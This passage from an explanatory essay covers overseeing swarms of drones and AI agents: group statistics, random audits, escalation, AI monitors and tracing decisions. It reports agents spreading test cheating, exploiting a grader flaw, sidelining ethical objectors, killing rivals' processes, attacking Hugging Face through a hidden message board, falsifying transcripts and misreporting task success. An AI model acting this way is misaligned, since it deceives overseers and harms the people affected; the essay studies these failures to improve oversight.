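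On one problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. A supervisor who inspected each submission separately could have counted the cheats, but would also have needed to know who had seen whose code to recognise that they were spreading, and from where.

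Neighbours may cheat for a shared reason, so the figures of 44% and 2% do not prove on their own that agents copied their neighbours. The team experiments are better evidence of cause, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw. The spread of cheating depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. All the network agents used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

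### Teams that do better or worse than their members

A group can also gain abilities through interaction. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that each searched an assigned part alone. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because it processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. The two methods were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both covered. But they had only 12 flaws in common, so the group found many that the separate searches missed.

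Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to make an online text game. It tracked two group statistics, the share of proposed code changes that entered the main version and how much agents worked on the same files. In swarms of 80, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Two newer models completed most of theirs, mainly because their agents avoided working on the same files.

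The second statistic showed that the newer models had mostly learned to work separately, though a supervisor who watched only completed changes would have concluded that they had learned to cooperate. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with a good deal of shared work. But all the swarms produced bad games, which neither statistic would have revealed.

In a third experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held a fact of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups built on the other models often failed to combine what their members knew and chose correctly in only 17% to 36%.

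Harmless instructions can conflict as well. When Anthropic told three agents each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without telling them about each other, they began locking one another out and killing one another's programs. In nearly all the runs with Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or did not end. A person would have had to compare all three instructions to foresee the conflict.

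In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents behave less ethically than a single agent built on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a business plan where the profitable choice might hurt people. The other two asked for software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers judged the ethics of the business plans by the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and the ethics of the software by how much misinformation it recommended and how many sepsis cases it missed.

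With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters scored 74 business plans without knowing which came from teams. The teams' plans averaged 0.38 out of 1 for ethics, compared with 0.72 for single agents' plans. Single agents refused unethical tasks more often, but this accounted for only about 22% of the difference in the plans' automatic scores.

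The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering the ethical problem, while a single agent given the whole task did consider the problem. Some team members objected by email, but the others ignored them and left them out of later emails. A supervisor reading the financial projections would have found nothing wrong. A count of messages might have revealed more, because it would have shown the objectors losing contact with the rest of the team.

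Using the newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethical gap between teams and single agents for the business plans and the sepsis task, but did not shrink it for news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with the two OpenAI models they tested. Teams are therefore not always less ethical than their members, but testing a member alone does not reliably show whether a team will be less ethical.

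### When nobody can see the whole swarm

A group statistic requires data from the whole group. Suppose two rescue organisations each send 50 drones to the same flood. One organisation's drones all fly north and the other's all fly south. Each organisation calculates P = 1 for its own drones, which indicates a perfectly ordered swarm. For all 100 drones together, P = 0, and the two halves may be heading straight for each other.

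Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in August 2026, call the same problem in AI agents a "population-scale monitoring gap". It arises when an organisation can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they form with other organisations' agents. If five retailers each use an agent to set prices, each retailer can examine its own agent thoroughly and still not learn that the five agents are keeping prices high together.

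The report recommends that organisations sharing an environment agree to report incidents to one another and build monitoring that combines their data. Some statistics require little sharing. Each rescue organisation could report the sum of its drones' heading arrows and the number of drones, which is enough to calculate P for the whole swarm. Counting subgroups requires the drones' positions as well, because a link may connect two drones from different organisations.

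Shared monitoring may also need an independent operator. Retailers that pooled their pricing data to detect collusion could make collusion easier. A marketplace that handles all the transactions could do the monitoring instead. But Reid and colleagues point out that agents on the open internet often have no such intermediary, so no one can see the whole population or is responsible for monitoring it.

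### Failures that begin with one member

One objection is that many group failures start with a fault that a check on individual members could find. Reid and colleagues themselves say that many of the failures they examine begin as a single agent's fault, which then spreads or grows. Anderson makes a similar point about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. An agent would probably not have found their hidden message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the swarm may have worsened existing bad behaviour.

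Vaid's results partly support the objection. The cheating in the networks began mainly with a planted cheater, and a model that refused to cheat alone also refused in a group. If every member had been as reliable as Claude Opus 5.5 was in those trials, this particular cascade could not have spread. Finding the first faulty member also usually takes less work than correcting hundreds of others later.

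But finding a fault does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still see the rejected code, and 34% of them went on to cheat. To stop the cheating from spreading, the system would also have had to hide the rejected code or warn the agents that had seen it.

The objection does not work for congestion or tacit price-fixing. When forty agents together overload a server, no single agent is at fault, because removing any ten would solve the problem equally well. None of the three agents with conflicting instructions was at fault either, because people made the mistake when they assigned the work.

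A test of one agent could predict some group failures if it imitated the group. For example, a developer could show an agent a cheat by an invented teammate that was accepted, and see whether the agent copies it. This costs far less than running 256 agents, and it would have exposed the weakness of most of the models Vaid tested. But the developer would first have to know that accepted cheats are a dangerous influence, and people are likely to learn about such influences by watching groups.

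## What does watching the group hide, and what can restore it?

Very different swarms can produce the same value of P, the measure of how closely the members' headings agree. A swarm with a P of 0.98 out of a possible 1 looks in good order on the supervisor's display, but nobody can tell from that number alone which kind of swarm produced it.

### Two swarms with the same P

Suppose that 1,000 drones should be flying north, and ten of them are flying south. The ten southward arrows cancel ten of the northward ones, so

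P = (990 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.98.

In another swarm of 1,000, no drone has turned round, but the headings spread evenly over the 20 degrees on either side of north. The eastward and westward parts of the arrows cancel, which leaves the average northward part. For an even spread of θ on either side, with θ in radians, this is

P = sin θ / θ = 0.342 / 0.349 = 0.98.

Two swarms of a thousand drones can have the same P even if ten drones in one are going the wrong way and none in the other are. P reduces a thousand headings to one number, so many different sets of headings give the same value, and a supervisor who sees only P cannot tell them apart.

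Displaying a count of the drones more than 90 degrees off course would help, because the count would be ten for one swarm and zero for the other. But somebody has to think of that count beforehand, and it would miss ten drones flying north at the wrong height. It also wouldn't identify which ten drones were off course, out of about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten from 1,000.

The same fault becomes harder to see as the swarm grows. If k drones out of N fly south and the rest fly north, P = 1 − 2k/N. Ten southbound drones reduce P to 0.8 in a swarm of 100, but only to 0.998 in a swarm of 10,000. In the swarm of 1,000, an alarm set to sound below 0.95 would not sound until 26 drones had turned south.

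### What else a summary leaves out

A group statistic can lose at least five kinds of information. The examples in this table are invented.

| What is lost | Drone swarm | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rare harmful acts | One drone crosses a hospital's landing pad | One edit in 12,000 deletes customer records |
| Reasons | Drones turn back because of smoke, or because of a faulty compass | Agents agree because each checked the answer, or because they copied it |
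| Local context | Flying at 30 metres is safe over a field but not beside a crane | Deleting a file is routine in a temporary folder but not in the accounts |
| Order of events | A drone drops its load before or after people leave the area | An agent runs the tests before or after its last change |
| Which member acted | Ten drones flew south, but which? | Someone changed the password file, but who? |

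A count of finished tasks can hide harmful acts even when they are common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how three models had completed customer-service tasks for a simulated airline and an online shop. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as misinforming the customer about the rules or claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done. The exact range is uncertain, because an AI model did most of the judging and some of the tasks were flawed. The agents also worked alone rather than in a swarm, but anyone who counts a swarm's finished tasks is relying on the same kind of success.

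The reasons behind a group's behaviour can be missing even when the behaviour looks familiar. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired 800 agents and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. Each partner chose how much risk to take for a larger reward, and the pair received the midpoint of the two choices. On average, agents moved their choices towards their partners', as people did.

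People and agents got there by different steps. From one round to the next, people responded both to the distance between the partners and to their partner's latest move. Agents responded about a fifth as strongly to the distance and not measurably to the move. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think agents would readjust as people do when a partner changes course, though someone who saw only the averages might expect them to. The experiment tested only pairs of agents built on a single model, so larger swarms may behave differently.

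### A swarm that finished all its problems

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of 100 research agents that shows how misleading a total can be. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, the agents worked on 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to open questions. They could message one another and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating, and an automatic grader decided which proofs to accept.

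In the first 57 minutes the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, and in the next 27 minutes the swarm "solved" the remaining 34. On a chart of problems solved, a supervisor would have seen the rate rise from about 39 an hour to about 76 until all 71 were done. The supervisor could easily have taken this for progress, since the agents had a library so that they could learn from one another.

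Anyone who knew the problems could have found a clue in the rate at which the swarm solved them. If a swarm tends to solve the easier ones first, it should slow down as it goes on, and this one sped up. But a useful new method could also have sped it up, so the chart alone would have justified a closer look but not an accusation.

Clark reports that 9% of the agents used the flaw readily and another 5% did so after hesitating. A further 24% refused and objected by warning other agents, reporting the flaw or stopping work, and 62% never noticed it. More agents objected than cheated, but the count of proofs revealed neither group. A count of complaints would have been a much better warning. The agents had a channel for complaints, but nobody watched it during the run, and the agents could not remove false proofs themselves.

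Some of the converts had concluded that the rule against cheating was a bluff, because they had seen cheats accepted without penalty. Others gave up on honest work after losing problems to cheaters, since each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a proof. A supervisor could learn these reasons only from individual agents' records, and each reason suggests a different repair, such as enforcing the rule or keeping problems open longer.

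The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* also reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, although the shares may have differed. The case complicates efforts to fix the problem with a more reliable total, because the grader that accepted the false proofs also produced the count, so the check and the summary failed together.

### Looking closely at one member

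The obvious remedy is to inspect individual members. A supervisor might open a drone's camera image and flight path, or read an agent's messages and commands. This can restore the local context, the order of events and some of the reasons for the member's actions. But reading 1,000 records for one minute each would take almost 17 hours, so the supervisor needs some way to choose which records to read.

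*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends looking at runs that hit errors or limits, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. Another cue is a model that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones. Reading a few exchanges before and after a suspicious moment can be more useful than reading the whole record. In the DeepMind run, a hard problem proved after very little work would have been a good place to start.

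Asking the member why it acted is less reliable. In Okada and colleagues' experiment, the agents also divided credit and blame for each result between themselves and their partners. Their answers had little connection with how far the agents compromised. Okada and colleagues warn against basing oversight on such reports.

Vaid found that agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote that they did so because it had been accepted. Since a model's written reasoning can omit the real cause, Vaid tested this explanation by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. When Vaid added one line to report that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% did. The drop supports the agents' explanation, but most agents still copied the cheat when told of the reversal.

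A supervisor of software agents can often rerun a case with one thing changed. It is much harder to repeat a drone's flight in the same wind. And examining one member, however carefully, does not reveal the faults of the other 999.

### Checking members at random

A supervisor can check members at random without having to guess where the trouble is. Suppose a swarm has 1,000 members, ten of which the supervisor would want to stop if she looked at them. If she picks 50 members at random, each of the ten has a 95% chance of being missed. She misses all ten about 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time, so she finds at least one about 40% of the time.

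For an exact figure, let N be the number of members, b the number of bad ones and n the number checked. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n members from N. The table gives the results for a swarm of 1,000.

| Members checked | If 1 is bad | If 10 are bad | If 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40% | over 99% |
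| 100 | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 260 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

Random checks therefore find common faults easily but often miss rare ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad members, the supervisor has to check about 260, more than a quarter of the swarm. On average, that sample will contain only two or three of the ten. If only one member is bad, a 95% chance of finding it requires 950 checks.

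A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 56 members were bad, a check of 50 would find none about one time in twenty. These figures assume that the supervisor recognises every bad member in the sample. If half of the bad members look normal when checked, the chance of finding at least one of ten with 50 checks falls from 40% to about 22%.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) do a similar calculation for AI laboratories in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that auditors pick pieces of research and question the people responsible, to find out whether anyone understands what the AI has produced. If a quarter of the pieces would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, and by the same formula they would need 459 if 1% would fail.

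Bodkin and colleagues conclude that auditors looking for less common failures need signs of risk to guide them. They would still choose some audits at random, which lets auditors track the failure rate over time. Random audits also have some chance of finding a new kind of fault, although audits guided by known signs find more of the faults that people expect.

Bad members may cluster in the same team, so checking whole teams can be more likely to miss them all than checking the same number of individuals chosen at random. If the swarm consists of 100 teams of ten and all ten bad members are in one team, checking five whole teams finds them only 5% of the time. Checking 50 random individuals finds at least one 40% of the time, however the bad members cluster. Whole teams are easier to check, though, because their members share files and a reviewer has to learn the background only once.

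Cheating in Vaid's networks clustered among agents with cheating neighbours, so once a supervisor has found one cheater, its neighbours would be far better candidates for the next check than another random sample. Timing also matters, because a sample drawn before the fault spreads may find nothing, and in the DeepMind run everything had happened within half an hour.

### Letting members ask for help

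Members can do some of the searching for difficult cases through escalation, a rule that makes a member or monitor stop and pass a decision to a person. The supervisor then doesn't have to find those cases, provided the members recognise them.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, worked out when an agent should do this. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, c the cost of a person's time and w the cost of a wrong action. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, so the agent should escalate when this is greater than c, which happens when

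p < 1 − c/w.

If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

They then tested eight models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. GPT-5-mini escalated about half of its decisions when its accuracy was roughly 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. If the right threshold were 75%, GPT-5-mini would act too often and GPT-5-nano would ask too often. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Training could largely correct the threshold. A model trained to work through the costs chose almost perfectly when given an accurate estimate of p, but its score dropped to about 84% without one.

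Agents also fail to notice that they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database problems with missing, unclear or contradictory details, and let them ask a simulated person for clarification. When models were given every detail, they solved 86% to 91% of the database problems in at least one of three attempts. When they had to discover the gaps and ask, the best model solved about 40% of the database problems and about 10% of the programming problems.

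The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may be better at judging when to ask. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model's judgement through training. But an agent that should ask and guesses instead is a particular problem in a swarm, because a confident guess produces no signal and other agents may build on it.

Agents can also overwhelm the supervisor by asking too often. If 1,000 agents each make ten decisions an hour and escalate 5% of them, the supervisor receives 500 requests an hour, far more than a reviewer can handle. Many of these may be the same question, since agents that share an unclear instruction will all have trouble with it. Software could group these requests so that the supervisor answers once, but a wrong answer would then mislead every agent that had asked.

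Escalation also does little about members that are confidently wrong or know they are breaking a rule. The agents that readily cheated in the DeepMind study did not need help deciding. The agents that objected did try to reach a person, but no one was reading the channel they used.

### Dividing the swarm among supervisors

A fault changes P more in a smaller group. Suppose 20 supervisors each watch 50 of the 1,000 drones. If the ten southbound drones are all in one group, P for that group is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6, which its supervisor can hardly overlook. If they are spread across ten groups, P is 0.96 in each, and the fault is still easy to miss.

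The warning can also be lost when reports from several groups are averaged. If P is 1 for 19 groups and 0.6 for one, the average is 0.98, and a commander who receives only that average can miss the problem, as the single supervisor could at first. Reporting the lowest value as well would preserve the warning. This works for P because people know that low values are bad, but a commander cannot ask for the extreme value of a problem that nobody has thought to measure.

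Employing many human supervisors is expensive, so an organisation running an agent swarm may use coordinating agents instead. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a coordinator's weaknesses affect everything below it. If the coordinator divides the task badly, the agents that receive the pieces usually cannot see enough of the whole task to notice.

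Details can also get lost between levels. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), coordinating agents described programming work in their own words to another agent that had not seen the original requirements. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator had a necessary detail but never passed it on. This count is a minimum because it excludes details that arrived after the other agent had written the code.

Repeated summaries make such losses worse. If each level of a hierarchy passed on an important detail 90% of the time, the detail would survive three levels only 73% of the time. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what was lost when agents handed on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record. A subgroup supervisor should therefore go back to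 the record before reporting, although this takes more reading each time.

### Using AI to watch the members

An AI monitor can read far more than a person, and unlike a random check it can look at every member. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measured what this costs and how much it misses, using 81 harmful and 68 harmless recordings of agents doing office tasks. In one version, a language model checked every action. In a cheaper version, the model checked only what simple rules had flagged as suspicious, which could be a single action or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.

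| | Check every action | Check selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Harmless runs flagged by mistake | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Text processed per run, in tokens | 47,800 | 14,600 |

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Selective checking used 69% fewer tokens than full checking but missed a few more harmful runs. Ten runs were missed only by selective checking. In five of these, the rules skipped the important action, and in the other five, the model checked it but judged it too leniently.

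The detection rates partly depend on Zhang and colleagues' decision to count a detection each time the monitor refused to read harmful material. This was a sensible precaution, but without it the selective version might have detected as few as 55.6% of the harmful runs.

Almost half of the recordings in the test were harmless, whereas in most swarms nearly all members would be. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 agents, ten of them harmful. Checking every action would catch about eight of the ten but also flag about 117 harmless agents, so roughly one alarm in 15 would be real. The selective version would catch about seven and flag about 58 harmless agents, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real. Either way, a person would have far fewer than 1,000 agents to review, but someone who sees mostly false alarms may start to dismiss them.

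### When monitors share the members' faults

A monitor is of little use against mistakes it would make itself. The clearest case is a model reviewing its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models judged the same kinds of action, either later in the conversation in which the model had acted or in a new one. Models judged their own actions more favourably in the original conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

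Having the monitor judge in a new conversation is an easy fix. Telling a model in the new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the problem came mainly from judging the code in the conversation where it was written. But the new conversation lacks the background to the action, so someone has to supply enough of it for the monitor to judge fairly.

A monitor from another company may still share the swarm's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

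*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after controlling for the models' accuracy. An organisation that replaces both its members and its monitors with better models may therefore reduce the total number of mistakes while increasing the share that the monitors cannot detect.

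Adding more monitors does not solve this. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful acts and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss the same acts, both miss 20%, and the organisation has paid twice. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated the effect for forecasts, where the errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is

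n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. However many agents join them, the figure never exceeds 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Spotting a harmful act is a different task from forecasting, so the number will not carry over exactly, but there too a tenth copy of the same reviewer probably adds very little.

Monitors that differ measurably from the members can help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text from how well a compression program could shorten their answers together. The most different pairs had about half as much above-chance agreement in their errors as the most similar pairs, but this was still well above zero. Differences in the meaning of the answers are easier to notice, but they did not predict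 agreement in errors in the same way.

People can also share a fault with the swarm, for example if they wrote an ambiguous rule and read it the way the members do. But their blind spots are likely to differ from a language model's, which is a reason to keep some human checks even if the monitor is more accurate on average.

Having people check a random sample of the agents that the monitor has passed is a slow way to find out what it misses. In the example with selective checking, about three harmful agents would remain among the roughly 930 that raised no alarm, and checking 50 of those would find at least one only about 15% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues describe a more direct test, proposed by Chan and colleagues, in which an organisation instructs an AI system to subvert the work and sees whether the organisation's oversight catches the subversion. If the organisation plants 40 faults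 and the monitor finds 30, it has a usable estimate of the miss rate, 25%, within hours, but only for the kinds of fault it thought to plant.

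## Can a decision made inside a swarm be traced afterwards?

Suppose during the flood search one of the sixty drones drops a life raft onto an empty car park. An investigator will want to know which drone dropped it and why the swarm sent that drone there. If two rescue organisations had drones over the district, the investigator must also identify the drone's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it was acting. A swarm may keep good records for one of these questions and none for another.

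### Which records to keep

| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which member acted? | Every member's actions, on a common clock, under an identity that no other member uses |
| Why did the group act as it did? | Messages, sensor readings, shared files and who read them, software versions and settings |
| Which principal stands behind the member? | A link from the member's identity to a person or organisation, and a note of whose task it was doing |

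Investigators need accurate clocks to order events in a swarm, because the events follow one another quickly. If every member's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times differ by more than 2ε. With clocks that may be wrong by half a second, an investigator cannot tell from the recorded times which of two turns came first if they are less than a second apart. A turn can pass through five drones in one second if each reacts to its neighbour in a fifth of a second. Messages also help to establish the order, because a message must be sent before it arrives.

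A thousand software agents in a swarm may run the same model, so a log that records only the model doesn't show which agent acted. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy a lasting identifier and logging the messages, intermediate results and context behind each action.

Reading the messages alone may not be enough to explain what a group did. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent, built on Claude Sonnet, created an empty file named after the list. Other agents found the file and took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

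The belief spread through the file without anyone sending a message about it. If there had been a record of who created the file and on what evidence, and of who later opened it, an investigator would have been able to trace the belief back to o3's invention and see how it reached the others.

An organisation can find out before an accident whether its records are good enough. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the records of a finished job and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have stepped in. The organisation can then measure how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take and which exchanges between agents they miss.

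### Decisions without an author

An investigation can fail because the record has gaps, or because nobody can identify the decisive step in a complete record. Better record-keeping helps with both problems, but not with what Reid and colleagues call "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no decisive step exists. An investigator can then attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group.

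A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose nine drones vote on whether to search north or south. If north wins by five votes to four, each of the five drones that voted north counts as a cause, because the result would have changed if it had voted the other way. If north wins by seven to two, no single drone counts as a cause, even though the log shows exactly how every drone voted.

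A swarm can do something that every member would have decided against. Suppose three drones are allowed to drop a raft only if somebody is in the water, the water is deep and no wires hang overhead, and they vote on each condition separately.

| | Somebody in the water? | Deep water? | Clear of wires? | Would it drop the raft alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
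| Drone C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The swarm drops it |

The log is complete and the software counted the votes correctly, but no individual drone's assessment supported the drop. The engineer who had the drones vote on the conditions instead of on the drop itself comes closest to being the decision's author. Lawyers know the same problem from courts with several judges, where majorities on each point can produce a verdict that most of the judges reject.

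When coordination is emergent, there may be no vote to examine. The six robots in the first section met at the average of their starting points, so if one had started 60 centimetres further east, the meeting point would have moved 10 centimetres east. An investigator could work out that each robot's starting point contributed exactly a sixth to the meeting point, but would not find a single robot that had chosen it.

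Investigators can rerun events with one thing changed only if someone has recorded the versions and settings needed to recreate the swarm. Language models can produce different results from the same starting point, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose agents delete a customer file in 40 of 100 reruns that include a certain message, and in 5 of 100 without it. If the message never prevents a deletion, it made the difference in about 35 of the 40 cases, or seven in eight. Investigators still cannot be sure that it made the difference in the real deletion.

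### The drone show in Orlando

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched 500 light-show drones beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one fell and seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The accident shows how tracing works in fairly good conditions, because such drones fly paths that people have prepared, and investigators did not have to reconstruct any decision the drones had made together.

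The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its final report, which WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarised in September, identified several errors in the settings.

| Setting | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the show | About 5 metres from the intended place | The software gave drones the wrong flight paths, and some crossed during take-off |
| Heading of the show | Rotated by about 7 degrees | The show moved about 18 metres closer to the spectators |
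| Update to the centre | Reached only 498 of the 500 drones | Two drones had different positions |
| Geofence, a virtual boundary | The laptop kept a 5-metre buffer that the company had cut to 1 metre twelve days earlier | The safety area was smaller than the company's standard |

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over where the drones stood. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings.

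The crew had little sign of these errors before take-off. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones at first failed to accept their launch data. The crew dealt with the network problem and restarted the whole fleet. All systems then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed, but the green status evidently did not confirm that the show was in the right place.

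The rotation may also have been hard to see on the ground. Turning a pattern by 7 degrees moves each point by about 12% of its distance from the centre of rotation, so a point 10 metres away moves 1.2 metres and one 150 metres away moves about 18. A group statistic might have revealed the misplaced centre if the software had compared the drones' average position on the ground with the centre in the program.

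The first visible sign of a problem was that the layers of drones rose unevenly. After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones directly and through the data they sent back. He judged it safer to let them finish than to pause the show and recover them in mid-air, and they landed without further incident.

The company found the rotation when it reviewed the drones' logs, and video of the show confirmed the uneven take-off. Each drone carried a memory card. The investigators did not travel to the scene, but the NTSB's laboratory received cards from about 42 drones that the company had recovered. The police found one more drone. Five probably fell into the lake, so roughly a tenth of the affected drones' own records were lost.

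Even with these records, the probable cause, a misplaced centre, did not become public until almost 21 months after the accident. The preliminary report had listed both the misaligned centre and a file of final flight paths that the crew had not sent to the drones.

Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, investigated a similar accident with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. Shortly after launch, the pilot could see the trouble in the sky and from errors on the control computer. But the drones automatically moved towards the show area, where more collided and several crossed the geofence. Records therefore need to show not only what a supervisor could see, but also what the supervisor could still do about it.

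### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test contacted one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts of individual agents' work. They could not read it all themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

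In both cases, investigators could easily identify the principal. Sky Elements flew all the drones in Orlando, and OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In Orlando, investigators traced what happened to settings that people had entered. But OpenAI said its agents had taken actions "that no human directed", according to a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

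It took a large investigation to establish which agents took part. The Washington Examiner reports that the attack was previously thought to involve one or two agents, and that OpenAI confirmed the new figure of 700. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring, but outsiders could still use the transcripts to study the events later.

The records missed a small fraction of the activity, and Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of many events. The investigators also mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project, and learned of the mistake only on their third visit to OpenAI. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. A swarm's logs should therefore be stored where its members cannot change them.

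Explaining why the group acted was even harder. One agent coordinated much of the work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received tasks that traced back to it. Yet even while it was active, it sent only about a tenth of all assignments. Anderson describes an agent that reasoned it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. If many agents continue for that reason, each one's decision helps justify the others', and the attack can go on without any agent having decided for the group.

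The transcripts do not show how far the agents influenced one another, because those that made contact were probably already looking for ways to cheat. To separate the effect of peers' messages from that existing inclination, researchers would have to rerun agents with and without the messages, as in the customer file example.

### From the agent to its principal

Sometimes an investigator identifies the agent at fault but cannot link it to an accountable principal. Reid and colleagues call this a "principal attribution failure". It can happen in three ways even when one organisation runs all the agents.

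Agents may share credentials. If forty agents from three departments use one account to edit the payroll, the payroll system's log will show the account but not the department. An agent may also serve several people without recording whose task it is doing, so the log identifies the agent but not which person it was acting for. Or the organisation may have given each agent an identity without properly linking it to anyone.

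Reid and colleagues consider these gaps fixable with existing technology. Each agent should have its own identity and permissions, and a named person should be accountable for its configuration and behaviour. An agent that works for several people also needs a record of which of them it was acting for in each task. All this has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because investigators may be unable to work out afterwards which of forty agents was using a shared account.

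Delegation makes a decision harder to trace. Suppose an agent without access to salary records asks a payroll agent to change one, and the payroll agent does so. Security specialists call the payroll agent a "confused deputy" because it used its own permissions for an agent that lacked them. Its log would correctly show that it changed the salary, but an investigator who stopped there would attribute the change to the wrong party. The log also needs to record the request and whose authority the payroll agent relied on.

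Helpers can also keep running after the coordinating agent that started them shuts down, and nobody may know that they are still running or whose work they are doing. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown on to the helpers and giving every agent a time limit. Tracing would also require each helper's identity to record which agent started it.

When a decision involves several companies, each company's logs usually cover only its own systems. The companies can agree to combine their logs in a form that reveals later changes. On the open internet, however, nobody has the authority to give every agent an identity, and an agent that has attracted attention can return under a new one. An investigator may then know exactly what the agent did but have no one to ask about it. Some laws require operators to keep logs, but a log that doesn't link the agent to a principal does not solve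 this problem.

### When only the joint result is visible

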